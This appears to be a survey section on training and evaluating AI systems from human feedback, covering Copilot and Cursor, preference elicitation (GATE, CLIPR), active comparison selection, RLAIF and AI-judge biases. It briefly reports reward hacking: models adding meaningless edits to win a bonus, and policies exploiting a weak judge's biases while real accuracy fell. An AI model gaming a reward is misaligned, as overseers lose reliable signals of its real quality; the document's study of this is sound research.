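Developers without much traffic can use existing code instead. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning for code completion usually relies on comparisons with code that a programmer wrote. One system builds artificial preference pairs from such code and trains on them with DPO.

GitHub trains Copilot's edit suggestions with a grader, a large language model that judges each suggestion against written criteria, according to its post about the feature. It doesn't use acceptance directly as the reward, even though it has millions of users. The November 2025 release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than the previous version and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, close to Tab's figures. The two products started from different baselines, so this doesn't show that the methods are equally good, but it does show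 that such a change is possible without training directly on acceptance.

A grader can also score suggestions that no user sees. For the 2026 Copilot model, Microsoft sampled eight responses to each training example and graded them all, whereas a user would have reacted only to the one on the screen. Microsoft could therefore take the next training step without first releasing the new version to users. A reward model has the same advantage. The grader still depended on people, since the team revised the grader's instructions over 24 rounds to match users' past decisions to accept or reject suggestions.

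Graders don't prevent reward hacking either. When Microsoft's team added a bonus for responses with several edits, models learned to add meaningless edits, such as trivial comments, so the team removed the bonus.

### Users as testers

Cursor's method involves its customers in the experiment, which Jackson and colleagues argue makes reward hacking easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users trying to get work done will react, so each attempt effectively becomes a bug report. This is a good argument for failures that users notice and the reward records. It is weaker for Composer's unnecessary clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalize them. The developers found the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and users had to answer the questions until they fixed it.

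Statistics on users' behaviour can also miss defects that a careful tester would spot. During the development of the 2026 Copilot model, two candidates passed the automated tests and an experiment with users. Further testing showed that they made suggestions too often, put new code in the wrong place and duplicated existing code. The team turned such failures into a small set of test cases and used it to screen later versions before they reached users.

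GitHub also experiments on its users, but it limits how many see an unproven model. Microsoft's team tested 24 candidates on small random groups, usually for one or two weeks, and stopped four experiments early, mostly because the results were clearly worse. Cursor's cycle is much faster, which leaves less time for such checks. Neither of Cursor's posts discusses consent, whereas the programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' study had agreed to the use of their data.

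The risk will change as agents take on longer jobs. Composer's users now typically respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for several hours. They think feedback will be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work. A faulty version could also do hours of work for many customers before Cursor received the first reactions.

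## Learning a user's preferences as written rules

When a programmer rejects a suggestion, the editor records the rejection but not the reason. A system can instead ask people what they want and store the answers as text, which a language model reads whenever it acts. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model interview people for five minutes, then used the transcript to predict their judgements. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, turned a similar conversation into a numbered list of rules. Neither method trains a reward model, though both use language models that companies had already trained on human preferences.

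### Five minutes of questions

Li and colleagues call their approach generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 wrote each question after reading the conversation so far. The researchers tested three kinds of question separately. The first presented a made-up example for the person to judge, such as an article they might want to read. The second was a yes-or-no question, such as whether they enjoyed articles about health. The third was an open question, such as what their hobbies were and why they liked them.

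The 388 participants each dealt with one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Afterwards they judged 16 articles, 28 situations or 54 addresses as test cases. GPT-4 read the transcript and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each one. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer, so an estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers tracked how far this score rose with each minute of conversation and took the area under the curve, which favours methods that learn quickly.

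Other participants spent up to five minutes writing a description of their preferences or, for articles only, labelling real examples. Open questions beat both alternatives on articles, beat written descriptions on email addresses, and did about as well as descriptions on stealing bread. After the full five minutes, the interviews generally still did better, though not always by a statistically significant margin, which suggests that part of their advantage was speed. People found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no.

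People also overestimated how much their descriptions covered. Those who wrote about articles gave their coverage an average rating of 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterward.

### From a question to a rule to an action

Hyk and Saisubramanian's system, CLIPR, handles requests such as "Get me something to drink with my sandwich", where several of the possible actions satisfy the request but the user prefers one. It first receives 10 or 11 example requests with their possible actions, but not the user's choices. It then asks the user about features, such as temperature, that differ between the options and that the conversation hasn't settled. It stops when the language model judges that it has enough information or when it reaches a limit, which was ten questions in the simulations and five in a study with people. Finally, it writes the user's preferences as rules.

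In an excerpt from that study, CLIPR asked whether the user liked drinks with a meal cold or hot, and the user replied, "Cold, always." CLIPR then asked about types of cold drink, and the user wanted them plain or lightly sweet, with no caffeine after 2 pm. The resulting rules included serving drinks cold and avoiding caffeine after lunch. The caffeine rule changed the user's meaning, since it would rule out an iced coffee at 1 pm.

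The paper's example of choosing an action uses nearly the same rules. At 3 pm the user asks for a drink, and the options are hot coffee, iced tea and cola. The model picks the iced tea, describes it as "non-caffeinated style" and rates its confidence 9 out of 10. All three drinks normally contain caffeine, so every option breaks a rule. The model has no way to point this out, because its instructions require it to choose from the list.

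If the user rejects the tea, CLIPR assumes that they also name the action they wanted. One rejection doesn't change the rules, however. CLIPR processes decisions in batches and considers asking another question only when the latest batch went unusually badly:

$$\mu - \text{accuracy of the latest batch} > \alpha\sigma$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over all batches so far, and α was 1.5 in the main experiments. Suppose the first four batches scored 90%, 80%, 90% and 80%, and the fifth scores 60%. The mean is now 80% and the standard deviation about 11 points, so the threshold is about 16 points below the mean. The fifth batch is 20 points below, so the model decides whether to look into the failures. If it does, it can ask the user a question, such as whether tea counts as caffeinated, and draft new rules. CLIPR adopts them only if they are at least as accurate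 as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged.

This last check protects good rules from bad answers. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, CLIPR accepted only 8 of 33 proposed revisions. The test for unusually bad batches can miss rules that are wrong from the start, because accuracy may stay low without ever dropping. CLIPR always considers a revision after the first batch, which gives it one chance to catch such errors.

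### How well the rules worked

The main tests involved no real users. Hyk and Saisubramanian gave each of three datasets a fixed set of invented preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the questions in place of a user, and the verdicts on CLIPR's decisions came from the known right answers. The table shows the share of decisions that matched the invented preferences, averaged over four language models.

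| Method | What it learns from | Kitchen requests | Tidying a house | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | Questions, then verdicts on its decisions | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| GATE | Questions | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| CIPHER, better version | Corrections to its decisions | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| TidyBot | Rules summarised from labelled examples | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| Examples in the prompt | Labelled examples | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
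| No preference information | Nothing | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

CLIPR had the highest average on all three datasets. Its lead over GATE doesn't show that rules work better than a transcript, because only CLIPR received verdicts and could ask more questions later. On a smaller kitchen dataset, again with a simulated user, GATE was right in 100% of scenarios similar to the examples and CLIPR in 94.6%. On less familiar scenarios they were almost equal, at 96.3% and 97.6%.

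Thirty people then tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER. On familiar scenarios, CLIPR was right 84.0% of the time, GATE 69.5% and CIPHER 61.4%. On unfamiliar ones, CLIPR was right 87.3% of the time, GATE 85.3% and CIPHER 80.5%, and CLIPR's lead over GATE was not significant. Participants rated CLIPR as the least effort and the least frustrating. But the scenarios had preset right answers, and the researchers used one fixed preference profile across all the methods. GATE's original experiments were more realistic because the model had to predict people's own decisions.

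CLIPR also used less computation, making up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER. But it takes more human effort than ten questions would suggest, because CLIPR needs a verdict on every decision to track its own accuracy. In the object-fetching test, a real user would have had to accept or correct 309 actions, one for each scenario. Some of those verdicts would take little effort, since people notice when a robot brings the wrong drink. Answering questions takes effort too. One of the prompts in *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents ask about preferences that will help with later tasks, notes that a question uses up some of the user's patience but can reduce future errors.

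### What people say and what they choose

Written rules help only if people's statements match their choices. One participant in the GATE study wrote that an email address should end with ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in .edu. For email addresses, the model's predictions were slightly worse with people's written descriptions than with no information.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who had stated how much they valued seven qualities in AI answers, such as creativity and factuality, and then rated answers from 21 models. The researchers measured each quality with a simple feature of the text, such as varied vocabulary for creativity. On average, people who valued a quality more did not give detectably higher ratings to answers with more of the matching feature. They did favour models that other people saw as strong on that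 quality, so their stated values were still related to their ratings.

Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less credit for length. This suggests that "keep answers under 100 words" is a more useful rule than "be concise". However, a model of everyone's ratings correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred 65.8% of the time, and adding that person's concrete requests improved this by only 0.13 percentage points.

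Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 people from the same dataset back about two years later and compared four assistants. One read a text profile of the user, two had trained on comparisons from the original study, and one had no added information. When people picked the best of four opening answers, they chose the assistant with the profile 17.7% of the time and the one with no added information 22.0%. They chose the assistant trained with DPO on everyone's comparisons 28.5% of the time, and a version that also adapted to each individual 31.8%. The assistant with the profile wrote the shortest answers, and its disadvantage was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for length. The profiles were also general descriptions rather than rules for particular decisions, so the result is only weak evidence against CLIPR.

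When a user's statements and choices conflict, the choice isn't always the better guide. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone learning a subject who keeps asking for direct answers. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), users reconsidered 611 decisions about granting access that a model had disagreed with, and sided with the model in 49% of them. Giving the models users' written privacy statements raised agreement with the users' decisions by only 3 to 4 points on average, and lowered it by as much as 33 points for some users.

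### How questions affect the answers

People partly form their preferences while answering questions about them, according to research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026). For example, people like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate rather than its death rate, even though both give the same information. CLIPR asked one user to choose between "healthier" snacks like fruit and "indulgent" ones like cookies, wording that makes fruit sound like the right answer.

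Li and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing people the model had interviewed with people who had written descriptions. The two groups judged the test cases similarly, although individual shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the group averages.

An interviewer can also get stuck on one topic. One participant told Mixtral, an open model, that they liked post-apocalyptic fiction. Many questions later, they asked to talk about running instead, but the model asked about articles on running and emergency preparedness.

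Questions may also make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock that had to be in place within a week. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Some of the assistant's recommendations broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others, and spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the assistant's answers, compared with 81. This matters for CLIPR, which can detect a bad rule only if users reject the decisions it leads to.

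### Conflicting and outdated rules

Hyk and Saisubramanian wrote 57 preference rules to create a consistent simulated user for the kitchen dataset. They had to rank the rules so that a preference for ceramic didn't override the choice of a frying pan. CLIPR's own rules aren't ranked, and its sample prompt doesn't tell the model which rule takes priority when rules conflict.

CLIPR also assumes that preferences stay the same. If they change, its check on new rules might reject a rule that reflects the change. For example, a user who always wanted cold drinks might start to want hot ones in winter, but the new rule would do badly on the decisions from summer.

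People often don't announce that something has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg, after which an assistant should stop suggesting cycle routes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the paper's May 2026 tests, handled 55% of such cases, though stronger models have come out since. In the simpler cases, it recognised an outdated fact 92% of the time when asked directly, but only 30% of the time when the user's request assumed the fact was still true. The researchers also built a memory system that reviews old entries whenever new information arrives and marks those that no longer hold. It raised a much weaker model's score from 9% to 68%.

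General preferences may last longer than facts about someone's life. Kirk and colleagues showed people their own 2023 statements about AI behaviour, and 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences.

An agent can also apply a rule outside the situation it came from. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that memory systems often store a preference as a general instruction, without its personal context, and agents then apply that instruction to unrelated tasks.

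### Reading and correcting a rule

Users can read written rules, and 29 of the 30 participants in CLIPR's study agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately. Someone who notices that "after lunch" should be "after 2 pm" can correct the rule in seconds. A reward model spreads the same preference across its weights, so developers would have to collect new comparisons and retrain it to make that change. People seem willing to make corrections. When Kirk and colleagues let participants edit their old statements, 47% did, mostly with small changes. Users can also give their rules to another language model, since Hyk and Saisubramanian found that many rules still worked well with models that hadn't written them.

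A correct rule can still lead to a wrong action. One of GATE's participants said an email address didn't need a full stop after the @ sign, but GPT-4o predicted they would reject an address that had one. In CLIPR's example, the model chose iced tea despite a clear rule about caffeine. The user could have read the whole list of rules without finding anything to correct, because the mistake shows up only in the model's stated reason for its choice. A user who saw that reason could add a rule that tea counts as caffeinated.

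## Reward models that need fewer human comparisons

A written rule is easy to correct, but only if someone can put the preference into words. A reward model avoids that problem by learning from comparisons. To be worthwhile, the alternatives have to improve on the reward models that need the least human effort, not just the one behind InstructGPT. Researchers have reduced that effort by choosing more carefully which pairs people compare, training the reward model on other data first, or having another AI system make the comparisons.

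### Choosing the next pair

A comparison is most useful when plausible reward functions predict different answers. Suppose a robot is about to carry coffee across a desk, and two reward functions are equally likely to describe what its owner wants. One rewards only keeping the cup away from her laptop, and the other rewards only keeping it away from her. Under either one, a path that keeps clear of the thing she cares about scores 2 points more than a path that doesn't.

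| Pair of paths | Picks the first, if she cares about the laptop | Picks the first, if she cares about herself | Information from her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from both / near both | 88% | 88% | 0 bits |
| Two almost identical paths | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Far from the laptop, near her / the reverse | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |

The robot can't predict her answer about the almost identical paths, but the answer would teach it nothing, because both theories give the same odds. The usual measure of information therefore subtracts the randomness that would remain even if the robot knew the true reward:

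$$H\big(\mathbb{E}[p_w]\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(p_w)\big]$$

Here $p_w$ is the chance that she picks the first path if the reward has weights $w$, and the averages are over all plausible weights. The function $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures how unpredictable an answer is. For the last pair, the formula gives 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. If she picks the path that avoids the laptop, the probability of the laptop theory rises from 50% to 88%.

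With a neural network, the hard part is working out which reward functions are still plausible. Christiano and colleagues looked for disagreement among several reward models. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, train a single reward model. They measure how quickly its fit to the data worsens as the weights in its last layer move away from their trained values. A weight that can move a long way without harming the fit is uncertain. The last layer has only about 512 weights, so the calculation takes little compute.

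To choose a pair of answers to compare, the system draws one plausible reward function at random and takes the answer that scores highest under it. For the second answer, the system picks either another strong answer or the one whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain. A setting controls the balance between these two options.

After 1,400 comparisons, the best setting predicted 59.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 56.1% when pairs were chosen at random. After 3,500 comparisons, it predicted 63.5% correctly, compared with 54.9% for random pairs. These gains are modest evidence because the larger test was a single run, the language model had only 70 million parameters, and another trained model supplied all the labels. The random version also did slightly worse with more data, so the results don't give a reliable estimate of how many labels the method saves.

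Choosing one pair at a time also keeps people waiting while the system updates. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proposes selecting a batch of pairs that complement one another, so that several people can answer at once. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart with synthetic labels, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward and needed far fewer comparisons than labelling every pair. The reduction depends on the task, because in the worst case the number of comparisons must still grow in proportion to the length of training.

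### Asking about what earlier teaching left unclear

People often teach a robot by demonstration first, but they can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may carefully avoid the laptop but give little thought to how close the cup comes to a person. If the robot treats every part of the demonstration as equally reliable, it will draw false conclusions and use its first questions to correct them.

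In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) sort the features of a task into those the person taught well, those left unclear and those that don't matter. They base this on the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of relevance. The robot keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the unclear ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. The information measure then favours pairs that differ on the unclear features. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

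The researchers simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, and started the learning from ten demonstrations. Across 20 combinations of task and unclear features, their method earned an average of 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five comparisons and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in a combination where the unclear features were the robot's distance from a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person.

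Twelve people then tried the coffee task with and without each part of the method, answering ten comparisons for each of two unclear features. Both the better starting estimates and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. Explanations also made the questions easier and reduced the perceived workload. But participants didn't clearly prefer getting explanations, and one wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature against the others. In simulations with one unclear feature, explanations helped at first and then made results worse, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the rest.

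The study tested the system's questions more than its ability to identify unclear features, because the system received the correct list of those features. Participants also received a list of objectives to apply. In real use, someone would still have to give the demonstrations and answer the comparisons, and the robot would need a suitable set of features to begin with.

### Mixed results for language models

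A language model's answers can differ in far more ways than a robot's paths can, so it is harder to tell which pair would be most informative. *ACTIVEDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs for DPO training by looking for those that would change the model's weights in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. In each round, the model writes three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and the system sends 50 of them for labelling.

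This usually produced a higher average reward than random selection with the same number of labels, in tests on summaries and long answers with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. A reward model trained on human choices supplied the labels and graded the results, so no person judged the final answers. Lin and colleagues add that selection methods differ less on larger models and noisier data.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapted the Swiss system used in chess tournaments to choose which pairs to compare. Their method beat random pairing when labels were scarce. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that standard measures of a good experiment don't suit preference learning, and report better results with selection rules designed for it.

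Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest contrary evidence in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They compared active and random selection on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, using several AI judges, and found that active selection did not consistently increase how often the trained model's answers won. It also made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long. Active selection did prevent some training runs from collapsing on one small model, Gemma-2B, but the benefit was much smaller on the others. They suggest that a modern model's own answers already vary enough for random pairs to teach it well.

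They tested only one selection rule, which favours pairs whose answers have very different estimated rewards. Lin and colleagues found that such a rule did worse than random selection on Llama 2. Late in training, a large difference often means that the model already ranks the two answers correctly. The negative result doesn't rule out better methods, but it shows that they need to be compared with random selection. The extra computation is easier to justify when a physician has to label each pair than when an AI judge can.

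### Starting from a rough reward

Engineers often have some idea of what a robot should do, even if they can't specify it exactly. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep that rough guess and use human comparisons to learn only a correction:

$$r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r_0)$$

Here $r_0$ is the initial reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $r'$ is the learned correction. Suppose a robot has to open a window, and the initial reward depends on how near its hand is to the handle. One clip scores 0.5 because the hand gets very close, and another scores 0.2. A person prefers the second because the window moved. The correction only has to raise the second clip's score by more than 0.3 relative to the first, since the initial reward already favors approaching the handle.

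Cao and colleagues tested this with five volunteers, who made 400 comparisons between clips of a simulated robot learning to open a window. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than one trained with PEBBLE, an established preference-learning method that doesn't use the rough reward. The volunteers were shown each clip's total reward as a guide, which may have influenced their answers.

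A scripted teacher allowed a larger test of the label savings on simulated tasks. The original schedule used 50 comparisons per round, or 5,000 in total. With a tenth as many, five per round, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the new method stayed at 85% or more if a person or a language model had written the initial reward. The method did less well with an initial reward learned from demonstrations, because the demonstrations covered too few situations.

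The method can work even when the rough reward is poor. In tests that removed the correction, the rough reward never produced more than 60% success. When the researchers reversed the rough reward on one task, the method still reached 100%, because the correction receives that reward as an input and can learn to reverse it. Wrong labels did more damage. With 15% of answers wrong, success on a button-pressing task fell to between 29% and 49%, though an established method without the rough reward reached only 2%. People still have to supply or check the rough reward and answer a few hundred comparisons.

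### Learning from recordings before asking anyone

A robot can also learn how its actions affect the world before anyone tells it what to do. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a system on recordings that have no rewards or human labels. The system learns which situations tend to follow from each action, and represents each situation as a list of numbers. A task is a direction in the space of these lists, and the system learns a policy for each direction.

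Human comparisons only have to identify the right direction, $z$. If $b^+$ and $b^-$ are the average representations of the preferred and rejected clips, the predicted chance of the person's choice is, up to scaling,

$$\frac{e^{z \cdot b^+}}{e^{z \cdot b^+} + e^{z \cdot b^-}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with $z \cdot b$ in place of the reward. Finding $z$ means fitting a few hundred numbers, whereas a new reward network may have many thousands of weights. The full method also adapts the representations to the task, which improved the results considerably. Strictly speaking, it trains no separate reward model, so it also belongs among the alternatives.

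On four simulated tasks with a four-legged robot, cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by about 10%. A script labelled these comparisons using the true reward. On datasets labelled by people, the method scored 89 on one pen-handling task, compared with 75 for the best rival, but on another it scored 70 and the best rival scored 76. It did about as well as the best rival at pressing a button.

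People still supply the comparisons, and the recordings have to cover the behaviour those people want. In one task, the robot had to reach the bottom right of a map, an area the recordings rarely covered, and it almost always failed. Reward models for language have a similar advantage, because developers usually build them from models already trained on a great deal of text.

### Using an AI judge to supply the labels

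In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model makes most of the comparisons instead of people. An early version, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, used written principles to guide a model's criticisms and preferences. This reduced the need for human labels about harmful answers (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), though people still had to write the principles.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made the first direct comparison of AI and human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Their judge was a version of Google's PaLM 2 model. Given instructions and two answers, it wrote out its reasoning and then gave a probability that each answer was better. They ran it again with the answers swapped and averaged the results to reduce the effect of order. If answer A got 70% in one order and 50% in the other, its label was 60%. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it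 for reinforcement learning as usual.

The direct version needs no reward model. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy is training. If it gives a 50% probability to a score of 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 9, the average is 7.7, which is converted to a reward of about 0.49 on a scale from −1 to 1. The judge doesn't go out of date the way a reward model trained on the policy's early answers can, but it has to assess every answer during training.

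People evaluated the finished systems. The starting model in the table had trained on written examples but not on preferences.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| Direct RLAIF preferred to the starting model | 74% | 66% |

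In a separate test, people also rated 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, and Lambert's 2026 estimates imply that they now cost less than a hundredth as much.

This is good evidence that AI labels could replace human ones on those tasks, although the models are now old. The researchers still used 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples per task to check the judge and choose its instructions, which is far fewer than a full preference dataset contains.

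### How far AI judges agree with people

How often an AI judge agrees with people depends heavily on the question. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had an AI judge and human raters check whether answers broke specific written rules. The judge agreed with the raters 86.7% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 88.9% of the time, so replacing a human rater with an AI judge loses little on a narrow task like this.

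Open-ended comparisons are harder. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 400 pairs with human labels. The best combination of model and instructions agreed with people 71% of the time, with ties counted as a separate answer, and cost about a tenth of a cent per judgement. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews the research and reaches a more favourable conclusion, that on subjective questions well-instructed judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. But *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that agreement varies with the task and the expertise of the human raters, and that a judge can give very consistent answers that people disagree with.

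An average agreement rate can also hide a systematic bias. Soumik gave the judges pairs with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings or bullet points. Four of the five judges strongly favoured the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Some judges also preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. The order of the answers had almost no effect, although it was a serious problem for older judges.

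Judges also tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs that judges that also handle images favour models from their own family. This bias is a particular concern for direct RLAIF when the judge and the policy start as the same model. Lee and colleagues used that setup for helpful conversations, and people still preferred the result to the starting model, so the bias doesn't always prevent improvement.

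A judge's biases matter more in training than in a one-off evaluation because the policy learns to exploit them. When Oh and colleagues trained policies with a small, weak judge, some won more than 90% of its comparisons against the starting model while their accuracy on standard tests fell by over 10 points. Training with a judge that favors bullet points could likewise lead a model to use them everywhere.

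### Checking the judge

Developers can reduce some biases by giving the judge better instructions. Soumik's most successful approach asked the judge for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, then repeated the comparison with the answers swapped. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points. According to *PromptOps* (2026), choosing a stronger model doesn't by itself remove the problem. It describes people still setting the criteria, reviewing mistakes and updating the instructions.

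A small set of human labels can also correct a large set of AI labels. Suppose an AI judge prefers the formatted answer in 85% of 10,000 pairs. People label a random 300 of those pairs and prefer the formatted answer in 57% of them, while the judge prefers it in 85% of the same 300. Subtracting the 28-point difference gives a better estimate for the whole set. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) builds a version of this correction into DPO. Mixing the two kinds of label without a correction may not be enough, since Lee and colleagues found that it did no better than human labels alone.

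Without such checks, developers may not notice that the labels are poor. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers randomly swapped preferred and rejected answers in a dataset. They had to swap about 16% of the labels for one reward model and 33% for another before the average gap between the two answers' scores fell by half. As the labels got worse, the scores also depended more on the length of the answers.

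The human labels used to check the judge should be checked too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people sometimes answer when they have no real opinion, and a judge that reproduces those answers will appear accurate. It recommends testing whether people's judgements change when the question is reworded. This requires more human answers per question, but developers can limit the test to the small set they use to check the judge.

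## Cost and reliability of the methods compared

Checking an AI judge against a few hundred human labels takes a few hours. Answering a robot's questions may take only minutes a day, but it continues for as long as the robot is in use. The table compares the main methods by who gives the answers, when they give them, and what else each method needs.

| Method | Who answers, and how often | Before or during use | What else it needs | Guarantee | How it fails |
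|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise reward model | Paid labellers, hundreds to tens of thousands of times | Before, and again for later models | A passable starting policy | None in practice | The policy exploits errors in the reward model |
| DPO | The same labellers, about as often | Before | A starting model that reports probabilities | The best policy, given unlimited comparisons and a large enough policy class | It overfits scarce or noisy labels |
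| Reward model with AI labels | An AI judge, with people checking a sample | Before | A capable judge | None | The policy learns the judge's biases |
| Recommendation menus | The user, about 5 to 25 times | During | A list of options and a starting belief about users | For one round, the best menu is also a best question | The starting belief rules out the user's real tastes |
| KnowNo | The user, when several steps pass the threshold | During | About 400 labelled cases | A chosen average success rate, if people answer correctly | The robot acts alone and is wrong |
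| Wildfire menus | The player, every turn | During | A game score, a trained agent and thousands of games for tuning | On average, as good as the person or agent alone, if the tuning works | The menu leaves out the right action |
| Near-equivalent treatments | The doctor, every few hours for each patient | During | Patient records and an outcome measure | A limited loss, if the estimates are right and the process has no loops | The outcome measure omits something the patient values |
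| Portfolio of policies | A planner, once per programme | Before | Forecasts of each group's benefit | A chosen share of the best score, for every balance of total benefit and fairness covered | One poor choice affects everyone |
| Cursor Tab | Programmers, at every suggestion | During | Very heavy traffic | None | Users accept bad code and reject good code |
| Written rules | The user, about 5 to 10 questions and then verdicts | Both | A capable language model | None | The model misreads a rule, or the rule goes out of date |

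Most of the guarantees depend on how well people answer. KnowNo's success rate, for example, falls with every wrong pick. The treatment sets are an exception, because their limit on losses holds whichever permitted treatments the doctor chooses, as long as the estimates are right.

The column on what else a method needs also includes much human work, such as the earlier users' choices used to set the prior for a recommendation menu and the patient records used to build the treatment sets.

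### How much one answer can tell a system

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pick from $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, and a complete ranking carries at most $\log_2(k!)$ bits. Suppose a person takes 20 seconds to read each option and 5 seconds to make each pick, and ranks the options by making $k-1$ picks in a row.

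| Options | Time for one pick | Most bits per minute, one pick | Time for a full ranking | Most bits per minute, full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 seconds | 1.33 | 45 seconds | 1.33 |
| 3 | 65 seconds | 1.46 | 70 seconds | 2.22 |
| 4 | 85 seconds | 1.41 | 95 seconds | 2.90 |
| 8 | 165 seconds | 1.09 | 195 seconds | 4.71 |

When people pick only one option, a menu of three is about 10% more efficient than a pair, and a menu of eight is less efficient than either. Reading time grows in proportion to the number of options, while the information in a pick grows only with the logarithm of that number.

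The best menu length changes if the person also has to read background that applies to all the options. A doctor who first spends a minute on the patient's notes would give at most 0.57 bits of information a minute with two options, 0.84 with five and 0.80 with eight. Longer menus make more sense when understanding the situation takes longer than reading each option.

A full ranking yields much more information from the same reading. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine outputs at a time, and Shi (2026) says in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* that this sped up the collection of comparisons. But the figure for eight options assumes that people rank eight outputs as carefully as two, which is optimistic.

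All these figures are upper limits, which a pick reaches only if every option was equally likely beforehand. The better an assistant can predict a pick, the less information the pick carries. For example, if the assistant expects its user to pick the three options 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, her pick carries at most 0.92 bits.

A person's answer can improve later decisions only if the system learns from it. KnowNo doesn't learn from the answers it gets, so asking improves only the current decision.

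### What the theorems say about longer lists

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses the case closest to a menu, in which a person sees $m$ items and picks one. There are $d$ items in all, each with an unknown quality score, and people make $n$ picks. If the picks cover the items evenly, the squared error in the estimated scores is of the order

$$\frac{d^2}{n}$$

for any small $m$. With twice as many items, people have to make four times as many picks for the same accuracy, whether they see two options at a time or five. The length of the menu changes only a constant factor. That factor could still matter in practice, but the theorem doesn't pin it down well enough to identify the best length.

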